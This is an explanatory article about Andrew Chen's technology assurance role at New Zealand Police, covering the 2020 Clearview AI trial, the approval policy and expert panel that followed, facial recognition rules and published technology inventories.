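# Andrew Chen and technology assurance at New Zealand Police

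## Who Andrew Chen is and how the review process began

Andrew Chen is a computer systems engineer who studied police technology as an academic before joining New Zealand Police as Chief Advisor: Technology Assurance. Technology assurance means checking the privacy, security, legal and ethical risks of a technology before and during its use. The Technology Assurance team at police headquarters reviews proposals from units that want to try or adopt a new tool, and advises the groups that approve or reject them. The process dates from 2020, when a specialist unit tested Clearview AI, an American facial recognition service, without telling the Privacy Commissioner or getting approval from the most senior police managers. Chen, then a university researcher, commented on the affair.

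### From university research to Police

Chen studied at the University of Auckland, where a 2014 course on artificial intelligence led him towards a doctorate. His thesis, *The Computers Have a Thousand Eyes*, was on a "practical and ethical" system for tracking people through video, according to the university's *Andrew Chen* (2022), a magazine profile. He also worked on using technology to protect privacy, according to *Dr Andrew Chen*, an undated staff profile from Koi Tū: the Centre for Informed Futures, a research centre at the university. In 2019 he took a part-time fellowship at the centre, working from Wellington.

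The Covid-19 pandemic made Chen a minor public figure. He explained the government's contact-tracing app to the media, met the officials who ran it, and took no government money for his commentary. In August 2021 he noticed that health officials did not seem to be using the Bluetooth data that about a million people were contributing. He wrote articles saying something must be wrong, and by his account the officials then found a fault they had to fix.

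His work with Police began in the same year, when they commissioned him and Nessa Lynch, a law scholar, to review facial recognition. The two made ten recommendations (Victoria University of Wellington, *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology*, 2021). By November 2022, Chen was also on the outside panel that advises Police on new technology.

Chen joined the police staff between November 2022 and July 2024. The University of Auckland profile from November 2022 lists his research, a venture capital job and his advisory seats, but no police post. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Facial recognition and the NZ Police* (2024), a notice for a webinar on 10 July 2024, describes him as a member of the "NZ Police Tech Assurance Team".

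Chen still gave the police title as his own in *Acceptable Use of Generative AI* (Chen, 2025), the slides for a talk at Victoria University of Wellington in March 2025. That is the latest dated evidence of him in the post, and it does not establish whether he holds it today. In September 2024, Policing Insight, the trade publication behind *The rise of facial recognition in policing* (2024), ran an interview that described him as a Senior Research Fellow at Auckland. The academic title is poor evidence that he had left the police, because the interview came out of research for a report published that June, and Koi Tū lists him as both an honorary fellow and the police's chief advisor.

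### The Clearview AI trial

Clearview AI sells software that lets an investigator upload a photograph and search the company's database for the same face. In 2020 that database held about 2.8 billion faces, which the company had copied from Facebook and other sites, mostly against those sites' terms of service, according to RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020). A match can therefore lead to an unknown person's name. In response to a later information request, New Zealand Police (2020) stressed that the software only matches faces and does not try to work out a person's sex, age or race.

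Police and Clearview were in contact by January 2020. On 31 January a Clearview employee promoted the product by email as a counter-terrorism tool. The company also supplied a test result showing 100 percent accuracy on photographs of members of the US Congress, although no independent body had tested the software. Police legal, privacy and technical experts met on 14 February, according to a briefing that Detective Senior Sergeant Greg Dalziel of the High Tech Crime Group later released. The group then took up a free trial of a small number of licences.

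There are two official counts of the searches. RNZ's *Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech* (2020) reported the first, which Tom Fitzgerald, the national manager of criminal investigations, gave in May 2020. He spoke of about 150 searches using police volunteers and roughly 30 using "persons of interest", which covered about five suspects. The one successful match was with someone whose photograph had already been in the media. Two months later, New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020) reported 133 searches with photographs of volunteers "and other available images", and 49 with real case data. Three users in Wellington and the upper North Island made those 49 searches between 20 February and 19 March, and noted no positive results. The totals nearly agree (about 180 and 182), but the second count includes many more searches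 with real case data.

The reviewers called the trial a "non-operational test" and pointed out that Police already give the media photographs of people they are looking for. But searching for a real suspect's face in a foreign company's system can affect that person, even if the officer regards the search as a test.

Fitzgerald concluded that Police had "proven Clearview didn't work". Emails that RNZ obtained show that the first searches used images of wanted people whom police thought looked Māori or Polynesian, and of "Irish roof contractors". Fitzgerald said the team partly wanted to know whether the software struggled with non-European faces, and that it did. Five suspects are too few to establish that. Chen gave RNZ a simpler explanation: Clearview drew largely on American sources, and software cannot recognise New Zealanders who are missing from its database.

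### Who approved it, and who did not know

RNZ first reported that the high tech crime unit appeared not to have sought the necessary clearance. According to the New Zealand Police review, however, the unit consulted the police's lawyers and privacy team, then briefed an operational governance group, which supported the test. The advice was that if the test went well, Police would need a formal legal review and a Privacy Impact Assessment (a study of how a tool collects, uses and protects personal information, and how to reduce the risks) before using the software as an investigative tool.

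Nobody took the proposal to the Police Executive, the force's top management. According to *Use of emergent technologies* (2020), a summary by the Independent Police Conduct Authority, the police watchdog, nobody consulted the Privacy Commissioner or the Government Chief Data Steward, who sets standards for the state's use of data. Andrew Coster, who became Police Commissioner on 3 April, two weeks after the last search, did not know about it. *Controversial AI software raises privacy concerns*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, includes a complaint that nobody had briefed Coster when he took office.

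It is hard to name a rule that the unit broke, though much of the coverage called the trial "unauthorised". According to Koi Tū's *On facial recognition, police, and regulation of new technologies*, the Privacy Commissioner told the researchers that consulting his office would have been good practice but was not formally required. The police reviewers took the same view, and linked it to the Commissioner of Police's legal duty to act independently in operational matters. Police had no rule about who had to agree before anyone tried a new tool.

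RNZ, the public broadcaster, revealed the trial on 13 May 2020. It had obtained the correspondence with Clearview under the Official Information Act 1982 (OIA), which lets anyone in New Zealand request government documents. On 7 and 11 May, police spokespeople had told RNZ reporters that the trial was still running, but Police later withdrew both statements. John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, learned of the trial when RNZ contacted him.

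### The assurance review

Coster ordered a review within days to make sure Police were not using or trialling anything equivalent to Clearview. On 18 May, RNZ's *Police 'stocktake' surveillance tech after Clearview AI facial recognition trial* (2020) quoted him as saying, "We missed that crucial consultation." The police watchdog, which had received several complaints, oversaw the review.

The reviewers counted close to 20 emergent technologies that Police had tested, tried or rolled out. "Emergent technology" is Police's term for new tools, and also for new functions or new uses of existing ones. The review ended with three recommendations to the Police Executive:

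- to consider putting the governance of emergent technologies in one central group, for stronger oversight and more consistent consultation;
- to consider a new policy with a standard process, so that a unit would submit its proposal to that group for approval beforehand;
- to consider a deeper study of the ethical and privacy implications of tools already in use.

Overall, the reviewers found police use of new technology "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through", and treated Clearview as "the exception that proves the rule". These findings call for some caution because the review came from the principal privacy adviser of the Assurance Group, whose privacy team had advised on the Clearview test. The Independent Police Conduct Authority nevertheless agreed with the outcome and the recommendations.

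Chen was one of the people who pressed for the document. In September, he filed an OIA request, *Report from the assurance review of pilot emergent technologies* (Chen, 2020), for the report and a list of everyone the reviewers had consulted. Police at first declined to release the report, saying they would publish it within five or six weeks, and withheld individuals' names to avoid a "chilling effect" on the Assurance Group's work. They sent him the documents in November. A month later, Chen and Allen (2020) argued in *NZ Police are piloting a swarm of new, hi-tech tools* that the public deserved to know more.

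### The first policy, the charter and the panel

Police published their first policy on emergent technology on 30 September 2020, a little over four months after the Clearview story broke. It covered contractors as well as staff, and extra functions on existing tools as well as new tools, according to New Zealand Police's *Police strengthen commitments to use technology safely and responsibly* (2020). Its central requirement was that a unit get formal approval from the Security and Privacy Reference Group (SPRG), an internal group, and then an endorsement from the executive-level Organisational Capability Governance Group (OCGG, now the Organisational Culture Governance Group). RNZ's *New rules for police use of innovative technology* (2020) reported that any test or trial without both would count as unauthorised.

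Under these rules the Clearview team could not have relied on the support of its own operational governance group. Calling the exercise a short test would not have helped either, because the policy was about tests. The policy documents mention that outsiders sometimes offer staff a product to try, and require proper scrutiny of such offers. Under the policy, senior oversight is also meant to let Police brief the Privacy Commissioner and others in advance.

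Police revised the policy from 2021 onwards to clarify its scope and steps. New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2024) introduces the Police Manual chapter that succeeded it (the trial-or-adoption policy). The Clearview episode also led to the creation of the Technology Assurance team. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use* describes the team's purpose as weighing privacy, security, legality and ethics alongside a procurement process that had focused on money.

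In the week before the policy came out, Police also signed the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, a set of standards for how public agencies use algorithms. James Shaw, the Minister of Statistics, had launched it that July, according to the government site data.govt.nz. 1News' *Police commit to new rules after unauthorised trial of facial recognition technology* (2020) presented the signing and the new policy together as a response to the Clearview trial. The charter is weaker than the policy. In 2025, when New Zealand had no law specific to AI, Chen listed it among the country's "voluntary commitments".

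The third measure was an expert panel of outside advisers to whom Police may refer a proposal. The assurance reviewers had suggested consulting the government's existing Data Ethics Advisory Group, and had cited the London mayor's ethics panel as a model. Police chose to set up their own panel. The panel was new in April 2021, when New Zealand Police (2021) announced that it would look at the facial recognition paper by Chen and Lynch. Its first chair was Colin Gavaghan, a professor of law and emerging technologies.

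The panel advises Police, who decide which proposals to send it "on an as-needs basis", according to New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies*. The panel gives its advice in confidence, but Police have committed to publishing it where possible. A consulting firm that reviewed the panel in May 2023 found that its advice had led to changes in proposals and had stopped some development. The firm also saw a need for more expertise in the Treaty of Waitangi and in te ao Māori, the Māori world view. It thought it was too early to judge the panel's effectiveness fully, because few of the proposals had run their full course.

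### Policing by consent

Police justify all this with the idea of policing by consent, which is that officers can do their work because the public accepts their authority, and that they depend on people's cooperation more than on force. New Zealand Police's *Police use of emergent technologies* puts the duty to assess a tool before testing it next to the statement that "we police with the consent of our communities". According to the 2020 policy documents, the public gives Police a "social licence", and people may withdraw their trust if they believe that officers have too much access to a technology, or if they cannot see how Police decide to use it. On this view, a lawful and effective tool can still do Police more harm than good if it loses them public trust.

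According to RNZ, the same documents describe openness as a way to dispel "unfounded concerns", and the assurance reviewers hoped it would help to "myth bust". Both phrases treat public worry largely as a misunderstanding for Police to correct. But in the Clearview case the worried people were right on the main point, and it took an OIA request to show this.

Policing by consent is also a matter of party politics in New Zealand. Coster championed it under a Labour government. Shortly after the 2023 election, the new police minister, Mark Mitchell, called the model a "failure" and urged a return to basics, according to The Spinoff's *Outgoing police boss hopes the role remains politically neutral*. Coster had defended it by pointing to violent clashes between police and the public in the United States. The idea remained part of technology assurance after the change of government. "The overriding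 principle for us is maintaining public trust and policing by consent," Chen told a webinar on facial recognition, according to the New Zealand Police Association's *Our place in the face race*.

### A critical friend

In the March 2025 slides, Chen described technology assurance as managing technology-related risks "for our people, for NZ Police, and for the public". These interests can conflict over a single tool. Software that saves detectives weeks of work may expose the force to a legal challenge or put an innocent person under suspicion. Chen said the work covered ethics, security, privacy and law, and that its strategic aim was to maintain public trust and confidence. He also contrasted "Can we do it?" with "Should we do it?", and said that deciding not to use a technology can be just as important as deciding to use it, provided that Police are open about it.

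The last slide had the words "Being a critical friend" and the team's email address. A critical friend is usually someone who wants a project to succeed and is frank about its faults. That describes Chen's earlier dealings with the health officials quite well, but his position as chief advisor is different. In 2021 he could take his doubts to a newspaper. He now works inside an organisation of about 15,000 people whose districts have some autonomy, and his team advises the SPRG and the OCGG, which make the decision.

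## How a proposed technology is assessed and approved

The SPRG and the OCGG make their decisions under the trial-or-adoption policy. The July 2024 text is the latest version listed in New Zealand Police's *Police Manual Chapters*, which has entries as recent as February 2026. A companion document gives the details. Its 2021 edition, New Zealand Police's *New Technology Framework* (2021), uses older names for the Technology Assurance team and the Chief Advisor's job, but its five steps and ten principles match those in the 2024 policy.

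### What needs approval

A unit needs approval before it tries or adopts a new technology, or uses an existing one for a new policing purpose. The policy also covers capabilities that Police acquire without asking for them. For example, a supplier's update could add face search to a video system that officers already use. Staff need approval before they turn on such a function, which they can seek only if someone notices that it has been added.

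The policy exempts routine replacements, security patches and minor upgrades, provided they add no significant new capability. It also exempts tools that do not affect Police's dealings with the public, even indirectly, and do not gather new data about people. A personnel system would usually qualify. A tool is not exempt just because it is lawful, and staff in doubt should assume the policy applies. Under the 2021 framework, this is the default assumption for artificial intelligence, risk scoring, biometrics (recognising people by their physical or behavioural traits) and anything the public might see as surveillance.

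The business owner (the manager or unit proposing the technology) first judges whether it is in scope, in consultation with the Technology Assurance team. Business owners have a reason to prefer an exemption, since it saves them work. As a safeguard, they must also notify the Chief Advisor of exempt tools so that the central record is complete.

### The five steps

New Zealand Police set out the process as follows:

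1. **Initial assessment.** The business owner completes a form, with the help of a decision tree, to establish whether the policy applies.
2. **Proposal.** The business owner writes a short document on what the tool does, why Police need it, how they would use it and what would prevent misuse. It also covers the cost and how to judge a trial.
3. **First review.** The Technology Assurance team checks that the proposal is in scope and sufficiently developed, and decides what expert advice it needs.
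4. **Full assessment.** A working group of privacy, security, legal and other staff discusses the proposal with the business owner. The team then writes a Policy Risk Assessment, and a cover paper with a clear recommendation and any conditions.
5. **Decision.** The SPRG approves or rejects the proposal. The OCGG's Executive Lead then decides whether to endorse the approval, or refers it to the whole group.

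The second approval can therefore come from a single executive, who may narrow the permitted use or require more controls. Under the 2021 framework, the OCGG may also overrule the SPRG. Neither group's approval includes funding, which the business owner has to obtain separately.

Police expect most decisions within four weeks of receiving a proposal. In an emergency, a unit can take its request to the Executive Lead through the Chief Advisor.

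A trial must stay within the approved limits and follow the approved evaluation plan. The Chief Advisor records the trial, and the unit must report on the trial's progress, end and results. Police need fresh approval to adopt the technology after the trial, and the papers for that approval must take account of what the trial found. According to the framework, this second approval should cause little delay because most of the documents already exist. Any later change in how Police use the technology also requires approval.

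The Chief Advisor's stated duties are mainly to keep records and pass on requests. The policy does not mention any power to halt a trial that breaks its terms. The Technology Assurance team has more influence over the outcome at the fourth step, when it writes the recommendation that both approving groups read.

### The ten principles

The team assesses each proposal against ten principles:

1. **Necessity:** Police have a demonstrable need for the capability.
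2. **Effectiveness:** They have good grounds to expect that the technology will do the job.
3. **Lawfulness:** The law permits what they plan to do with it.
4. **Partnership:** Police have considered Māori, Pacific and other perspectives, and consulted the communities affected.
5. **Fairness:** They have considered possible bias in the data or the use, and reduced the risk.
6. **Privacy:** They have considered the effects on privacy, and reduced the risks.
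7. **Security:** They have done the same for data and information security.
8. **Proportionality:** Any harm to individuals, groups or the wider community is proportionate to the need and the benefits.
9. **Oversight and accountability:** Rules, audits and reports will ensure that staff use the technology only as intended.
10. **Transparency:** The public can learn about the technology, its use and how to challenge a bad outcome.

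The framework divides these principles into more specific statements. One statement under proportionality, for example, is that there should be no other viable way to get the same benefits with less harm. The Policy Risk Assessment addresses every statement, usually in two to five sentences, and gives each answer a colour. Green means full compliance, orange means compliance with conditions or further work, and red means the proposal has not demonstrated compliance. There is no total score. A proposal should meet every statement that applies to it, although a trial may go ahead with some questions open if its purpose is to answer them.

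### Who assesses what

The Policy Risk Assessment draws on more specialised assessments. If a proposal needs a Privacy Impact Assessment, the Chief Privacy Officer produces it with the business owner. The Chief Information Security Officer does the same for a security assessment, which covers matters such as storage and the risk of intrusion. Either assessment can lead to changes in the proposal before it reaches the SPRG.

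The algorithm questionnaire is for tools that depend heavily on an algorithm, such as software that scores risk or searches data for suspects. It covers data, testing, errors, bias and monitoring. The business owner completes it, together with the supplier if the algorithm comes from outside Police.

Advice on te ao Māori covers the Treaty of Waitangi, the technology's possible effects on Māori, and whether Police would treat data as taonga (treasure). The team may commission this advice from a specialist, and the team's cover paper must specifically address te ao Māori.

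Under the framework, the team is expected to base its judgement largely on the proposal and the supporting assessments, so it depends on other people's information. The business owner and the supplier have reasons to present the technology favourably. The framework therefore calls for an assessment or peer review of technical adequacy, and for use or testing of the technology in New Zealand. Assessors should also ask for more evidence when a claim is weak, and record any remaining doubt.

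Police may still fail to follow good advice after a technology is approved. The NZ Herald reported that Police were using a system before they had set up the audits recommended in its Privacy Impact Assessment. A police spokesperson said "ad hoc audits" were under way. Thomas Beagle, chair of the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, replied that Police should not start using such systems until the oversight was ready.

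### Human rights and police photographs

The policy requires submissions to consider human rights, including legal privacy obligations. These are most relevant to lawfulness, privacy and proportionality. A court case about an ordinary phone camera shows that the way a tool is used can matter a great deal.

At 4.20 am on 5 November 2019, police stopped a car in West Auckland and impounded it because the driver was unlicensed. Mahia Tamiefuna, a passenger, had to get out. A detective sergeant photographed him on the footpath and put one picture, with his name and other details, into the National Intelligence Application, a police database. The officer was not investigating a particular offence. The photographs later helped convict Tamiefuna of aggravated robbery, because the clothes he was wearing closely resembled those of a man in security footage.

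In April 2025, the Supreme Court, in *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), quashed Tamiefuna's conviction and ordered a retrial. The Crown had argued that people in public must expect others to see and film them, and that police have a common law power to gather intelligence. The majority accepted that this power exists but held that it does not extend to searching people for general intelligence. The judges considered the events together to be a search, because Tamiefuna had to leave the car and the officer photographed him and stored the picture under his name with few controls on its later use. No statute authorised the search, and it breached section 21 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act, which protects people against unreasonable search. Allen-Franks (2025), in *Police in the wrong over unlawful photo*, called the majority's reasons "clear and compelling".

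Under the 2021 framework, assessors should similarly focus on the proposed use, since a technology is seldom harmful or beneficial in itself. In its judgment, the court also quoted an earlier inquiry's warning that officers can run such photographs through facial recognition software, which makes it more important that Police collect and keep them lawfully.

Parliament has since changed the law through the Policing Amendment Act, which received royal assent on 24 September 2026. The Act reaffirms that officers may take pictures and record sound in public, and may gather personal information if the purpose is lawful, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026). New Zealand Police argued in *The Policing Amendment Bill Proposed changes 2026* (2026) that the courts and regulators had left officers with less freedom to take pictures than the public has. This comparison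 leaves out a large part of the court's reasoning, since a member of the public who takes a picture cannot add it to a police intelligence file.

Police said the bill created no new powers and the Privacy Act and the Bill of Rights Act would still apply. The Privacy Commissioner had asked for powers to make regulations on safeguards. Parliament's Justice Committee "seriously considered" recommending them but declined, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. It should now be easier to show that a proposal relying on police photographs is lawful, but the team still has to consider privacy and proportionality.

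### The expert panel

The SPRG or the Executive Lead can refer a proposal to the expert panel, and the Technology Assurance team can recommend a referral. The 2021 framework provides for an independent chair and up to five other members. An undated New Zealand Police page on the panel lists Michael Macaulay, a professor of public administration, as chair. The other members are Jennifer Brown, a specialist in police psychology; Lindsey MacDonald, a political philosopher; Megan Tapsell, a technology manager at a bank; Colin Gavaghan; and Nessa Lynch. New Zealand Police's *Q&A*, also undated, lists Marion Oswald and Khylee Quince instead of Tapsell, Gavaghan and Lynch.

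The panel makes recommendations to the Commissioner of Police but cannot block a proposal. It has typically met about four times a year, so a referral is hard to fit into a four-week decision. The SPRG can, however, defer approval while it waits for the panel's advice.

Because the panel advises in confidence, outsiders can compare its advice with the eventual decision only if Police publish both. The consultants who reviewed the panel in 2023 suggested regular reports, perhaps twice a year, on its work and what Police did in response. They also wanted its advice to be easier to find on the police website.

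Police have sometimes consulted the panel early. They asked about wider use of ANPR (cameras and software that read number plates) in vehicles before making a formal proposal, when advice could still influence it. They also sought the panel's views on Zavy, a social media analysis tool, and two algorithms for geographic profiling.

The members come from outside the police, but there are few experts in the field. Lynch, who co-wrote the 2021 facial recognition review with Chen, is a former academic director of the Royal New Zealand Police College.

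### Facial recognition: the 2021 review

Lynch and Chen spent six months on their review for Police, *Facial Recognition Technology* (Lynch and Chen, 2021). They interviewed staff in 12 business areas and reported having "unfettered access" to relevant people and documents. The interviewees could check a draft for accuracy, and the expert panel commented on it.

Lynch and Chen found that Police's current and imminent uses of facial recognition were few and relatively low-risk. They included unlocking phones, matching identity records and searching lawfully acquired footage after an event. A blanket ban would have covered these as well as the most intrusive uses. The researchers found no evidence that Police were using or formally planning live facial recognition, which identifies people as a camera films them.

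They saw more serious problems with live use. It could discourage people from attending protests, there was little evidence that it worked well enough to justify its cost, and Māori were likely to bear most of the impact. More than three years before the Tamiefuna judgment, they also warned that using a facial recognition camera in public without a warrant might count as a search.

Their first recommendation was to continue the pause on considering live facial recognition. Others included reviewing how Police collect and keep facial images, setting rules for access to other organisations' systems, and working in partnership with Māori. They also endorsed the approach in the draft technology framework, which Chen's team later applied. Police accepted all ten recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *No live facial recognition for New Zealand police in self-regulation pledge*.

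### Facial recognition under the ten principles

New Zealand Police published the policy that followed, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, in August 2024 and reissued it in October 2025, so some details may have changed. The 2024 text allows trained and authorised staff to search retrospectively, meaning after a "significant delay" from when the image was captured. It sets no minimum delay, so it is unclear whether a search of footage from ten minutes ago would count as live.

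The need for the technology is fairly easy to show. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect used to circulate it among colleagues and wait for someone to recognise the face. Detective Inspector Craig Mason told the New Zealand Police Association that a four-person team at headquarters can now usually complete a request within a day or two. There is less public evidence that the technology works. Mason said investigators' feedback was positive, but gave no figure for how many searches had identified the right person.

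The policy requires Police to have obtained the suspect's image lawfully and to have lawful access to the images they compare it with. This is a demanding condition because Police have a poor record of keeping photographs. RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* reported that Police held thousands of unlawfully gathered images, mostly of young Māori, and were looking for a way to delete them on the Privacy Commissioner's orders.

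The team searches photographs of prisoners, returning offenders, child sex offenders and firearms licence holders, but not passport or driver licence photographs. This limits the effect on privacy, though the team still searches photographs of people who only applied for a firearms licence.

The rules on fairness are vaguer. The system must have "sufficiently high accuracy" and no "unacceptable level of bias", but the policy sets no threshold for either. In 2021, Lynch and Chen knew of no studies of accuracy for New Zealand's population. On partnership, the policy commits Police to engaging with communities before any decision on live use, but has no such commitment for retrospective searches.

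Human checks are the strongest part of the process. The investigator's supervisor must approve a request before the team receives it. The software then produces a list of candidates, and a trained examiner compares the faces feature by feature. A second examiner reviews the comparison, and the unit's supervisor approves it before it is sent back. Investigators may use the result as a lead but not as evidence. The policy also requires annual statistics and, where the system allows it, a log of searches.

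These checks cannot protect people from searches that staff make outside approved systems. In September 2024, RNZ's *NZ police accessed second online facial recognition website Facecheck.ID* (2024) reported that 22 staff had used police devices to access PimEyes, a public face search site that Police had not authorised. Staff had also connected to Facecheck.ID, a similar unauthorised site, 274 times in the previous year.

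Proportionality depends heavily on which cases the team accepts. In a July 2024 webinar, Chen said, "We're not going out fishing, or just hoping we find something useful." He said the aim was to make human work more efficient and accurate, and that public trust came first. The early searches covered offences such as murder, aggravated robbery and sexual offending. But the policy does not restrict searches to serious crime, and permits them for an active investigation "or other lawful basis". Detective Inspector Sonya Douglas said the team would be able to take on other kinds of offending as its capability grew.

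The published counts of facial recognition searches are small. RNZ's *NZ Police used facial recognition technology 89 times since 2022* (2024) reported 89 retrospective searches and no live ones between 21 March 2022 and 3 September 2024. The Police Association gave a figure of 98 "as of September 19" in an undated article. The year was almost certainly 2024, because the article describes Chen's July webinar as recent, and a 2025 date would mean that a specialist team made only nine more searches in over a year. With the 2024 date, the two figures are consistent with a single running total that rose by nine in 16 days.

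### The exception for live use

A proposal to try or adopt live facial recognition must go through the trial-or-adoption policy. For a one-off use, however, an officer of Superintendent rank or above can give permission if there is an immediate risk to life and the technology could safely reduce the harm. This bypasses both approving groups, and the facial recognition policy does not require the officer to contact the Chief Advisor first. The policy also does not specify which system the officer would use. RNZ reported that Police had at least four other systems capable of facial recognition but had not set them up for that use.

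James Sweetland, a researcher who interviewed 34 experts for Policing Insight, considers the growing use of live facial recognition in England and Wales "justified and proportionate", though not without problems. He expects facial recognition to spread considerably over the next decade, but thinks New Zealand is sensible to hold back if public support is limited. He also thinks public opinion may change as the technology becomes more common elsewhere. Chen pointed out that the countries that seem most innovative tend to have more crime and a very different kind of law enforcement, so their experience may not apply to New Zealand.

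Both men treat public trust as a condition for wider use. In 2021, Lynch and Chen found few studies of what New Zealanders thought about facial recognition, so Police would need better evidence before citing public opinion to justify live searches.

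## What Police publish about the technology they use

The first public inventory of Police's newer tools was part of the assurance review that Coster ordered after the Clearview AI trial. Police's Assurance Group completed it in July 2020, before the Technology Assurance team existed and while Chen was still at the University of Auckland.

### The 2020 stocktake

The reviewers asked National Operations about Clearview and similar tools, and the Service Delivery Group about AI in digital services. They also asked other units, including the legal and research staff. According to New Zealand Police, the reviewers then compared the trials with a set of 2018 government principles for the safe use of data. To report quickly, they approached only the units they considered relevant, and they left out covert surveillance under the Search and Surveillance Act 2012. Webb (2020), the police's director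 of assurance, told Chen in a letter that the reviewers had consulted police staff, and that conversations with the Privacy Commissioner's office and Statistics New Zealand came afterwards.

The stocktake has 18 entries for technologies that Police had tested, tried or rolled out. They include BriefCam, which searches security footage for a known face or a vehicle and was expected to cut six weeks of viewing to two hours. Others are Griffeye, which identifies images of child abuse, and MobileLocate, which finds lost people through their phones. Some, such as "Ella", a digital assistant that greeted visitors in the headquarters lobby, have little to do with investigations. A second list covers ideas under consideration, including chatbots and body-worn cameras, although Police had paused work on the cameras.

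The level of detail varies widely. The Clearview entry gives dates and search counts, while the entry on drones is one sentence long. The reviewers named the group that approved BriefCam, but recorded that nobody had formally approved a tool for copying data from darknet sites, and that it was unclear whether anyone had approved a system for finding people who share child abuse material. The last two entries are hard to reconcile with the reviewers' closing statement that Police had "appropriately" considered privacy, law and ethics before deployment. The reviewers were more cautious in their front-page summary, writing that Police appeared to have done so "to varying degrees".

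The reviewers also wrote that many police tools had a facial recognition function that Police did not use. But their list included BriefCam and NewX, which staff were already using to search copies of seized computers for faces, guns and tattoos. Jevon McSkimming, a deputy commissioner, later made the narrower claim that Police had no "public-facing" facial recognition, according to RNZ's *Audit reveals new tech tools in police's digital armoury* (2020).

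### Chen's criticism

Police released the stocktake under the OIA to Mackenzie Smith, a former RNZ reporter, and then asked him to delete it. He refused. McSkimming blamed an "over-energetic" official who had skipped the proper sign-offs, and said Police still meant to publish the document.

Chen told RNZ that the stocktake of police technology lacked critical detail. Nothing on the list concerned or surprised him, and he thought its main value was showing people what to ask about next. He objected more strongly to the secrecy around suppliers. Vodafone's website had more information about police drones than the stocktake did, and Chen saw a problem when a company named Police as a customer but Police would not disclose the relationship themselves.

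Chen and Allen developed the criticism later that month. They wanted to know how a tool gets from an idea to everyday use, who decides, and by what criteria. They also wanted to see which trials the approving groups were considering or had approved, and how Police audited tools already in use. They were concerned that tools might have different effects when combined, such as when number plate recognition is used on a drone. They suggested that Police set public "red lines", such as a pledge not to use facial recognition on live camera feeds, and review them every five years.

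Police have since answered the question about process most fully, in their policy on trialling or adopting technology. They have also kept the pause on live facial recognition, except in emergencies. Their published answers to the other questions, which are about particular tools and how officers use them, are less complete.

### The Technology Capabilities List

Police issued the first Technology Capabilities List in July 2021. It ranged from the dive squad's equipment to speed cameras and 3D photogrammetry (making 3D models from photographs), according to New Zealand Police's *Technology list and panel advice show Police technology policies are working* (2021). Police promised to keep it updated, but the 64-page edition of April 2025 was the first in two years, according to RNZ's *Police trial data extraction tech aimed at wearable devices* (2025). That edition covers tools that Police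 have, are testing, or have tried and rejected. Listing the rejected tools is useful because the public would otherwise have little record of them.

One of the trials was of MOBILEdit, software from a Czech company that extracts data from smartwatches and other wearable devices. Police may use it only on devices they have obtained lawfully under a search warrant or with consent. The software can also sort the data it finds, but Police expected to make limited use of this because they have other analysis tools. The list names the product and explains its purpose, which is much more detail than the stocktake gave on drones or NewX. However, the list describes what Police permit, and RNZ's report had no figures for how many devices Police had searched or what they had found.

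Police were running four other trials at the time. Two tested Microsoft AI tools, which staff used only on internal police information. One of these tools searched for documents that a strict keyword search would miss, and it had controls against leaks to outsiders. Another trial tested software that stitches drone footage together, and the last tested devices for sharing text, audio and images over a secure network in central Auckland.

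New Zealand Police say the list contains "significant public facing" technologies and some others. Police decide what is significant, so they may use tools that are not listed. The October 2025 edition includes no translation tools, for example, which could mean that Police had none or that they did not think them worth listing. Police publish the list in the organisation's name, without crediting the Technology Assurance team.

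### Algorithms and the expert panel

Police commissioned Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the algorithms they were using or developing and to advise on best practice. Police published the report in July 2021, along with the first advice from the expert panel. According to the Police summary, the consultants found the basic use of algorithms sound but wanted improvements in specific areas, including more attention to te ao Māori.

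Both the consultants and the panel raised concerns about an algorithm for road policing. Police acknowledged the concerns and announced that they were no longer developing it. The algorithm was not in the stocktake a year earlier, either because work on it began later or because the reviewers missed it. Police accepted all the panel's advice and all but one of Taylor Fry's recommendations, and the panel had given further advice on that one.

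Since June 2023, Police have published short accounts of the panel's advice under the title "We asked, they said, we did". Police list 14 of them, on subjects from geographic profiling to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). These accounts partly provide the regular reporting that consultants recommended in May 2023. But they give Police's version of both the advice and the response, and some came late. The one on the 2021 facial recognition review appeared about 18 months after the review.

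### The review of 20 proposals

The document most clearly connected with Chen's team is a review of 20 technology proposals from 2021 to 2023. Police list the review under the Technology Assurance name, though at least some of the proposals probably predate Chen's arrival. The reviewers followed each proposal through its life cycle and qualitatively assessed feedback from the team's internal stakeholders. Police say the reviewers used this assessment to identify improvements to the policy and the process. The expert panel also advised on the review, and Police published an account of that advice in August 2025.

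Feedback from colleagues is a sensible way to find out where a process is slow or confusing. It is weaker evidence of whether the approving groups made good decisions, because the people affected by the technology were not asked. A review of submitted proposals also misses units that never submitted one.

### The Auror review

Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) is the best test of what publication can achieve, because Police have released several years of figures on it. For ANPR, Police rely mainly on two Auckland companies, Auror and SaferCities, whose platforms connect to thousands of cameras at shops, petrol stations and main roads. An officer who enters a number plate can see where cameras have recorded the vehicle over the past 60 days. Auror also lets retailers send crime reports to Police.

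In 2025, Police released a 35-page review of how well Auror supported their work and what risks it carried. The reviewers found that Auror helped fight crime and had many uses. They could not measure its effectiveness beyond retail crime because nobody recorded the results centrally, according to RNZ's *Lawyers challenge widespread police use of number-plate software as evidence* (2025). Retailers were also sending more reports than Police could investigate.

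The reviewers were more critical of access. Anyone with a police email address could log in, more than 8,500 people in all, including many with no operational need. The system did not require them to enter a lawful basis for a search. The reviewers warned of misuse, deliberate or not, and noted that Police had been told about these problems before, according to RNZ's *Police too loose with number plate recognition system, review finds* (2025). They recommended tighter access, clearer records of purpose and more audits. Checking for actual misuse was outside their scope. RNZ called the review a police review and did not attribute it to Chen's team.

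New Zealand Police's *ANPR User Guidance* is stricter than the software was. It requires a "legitimate investigative reason" for every use and warns staff that Police log and audit their activity. Many of the reasons in Auror's logs are vague. In 2023, about one in five searches were labelled "intelligence gathering", which gives an auditor little to check.

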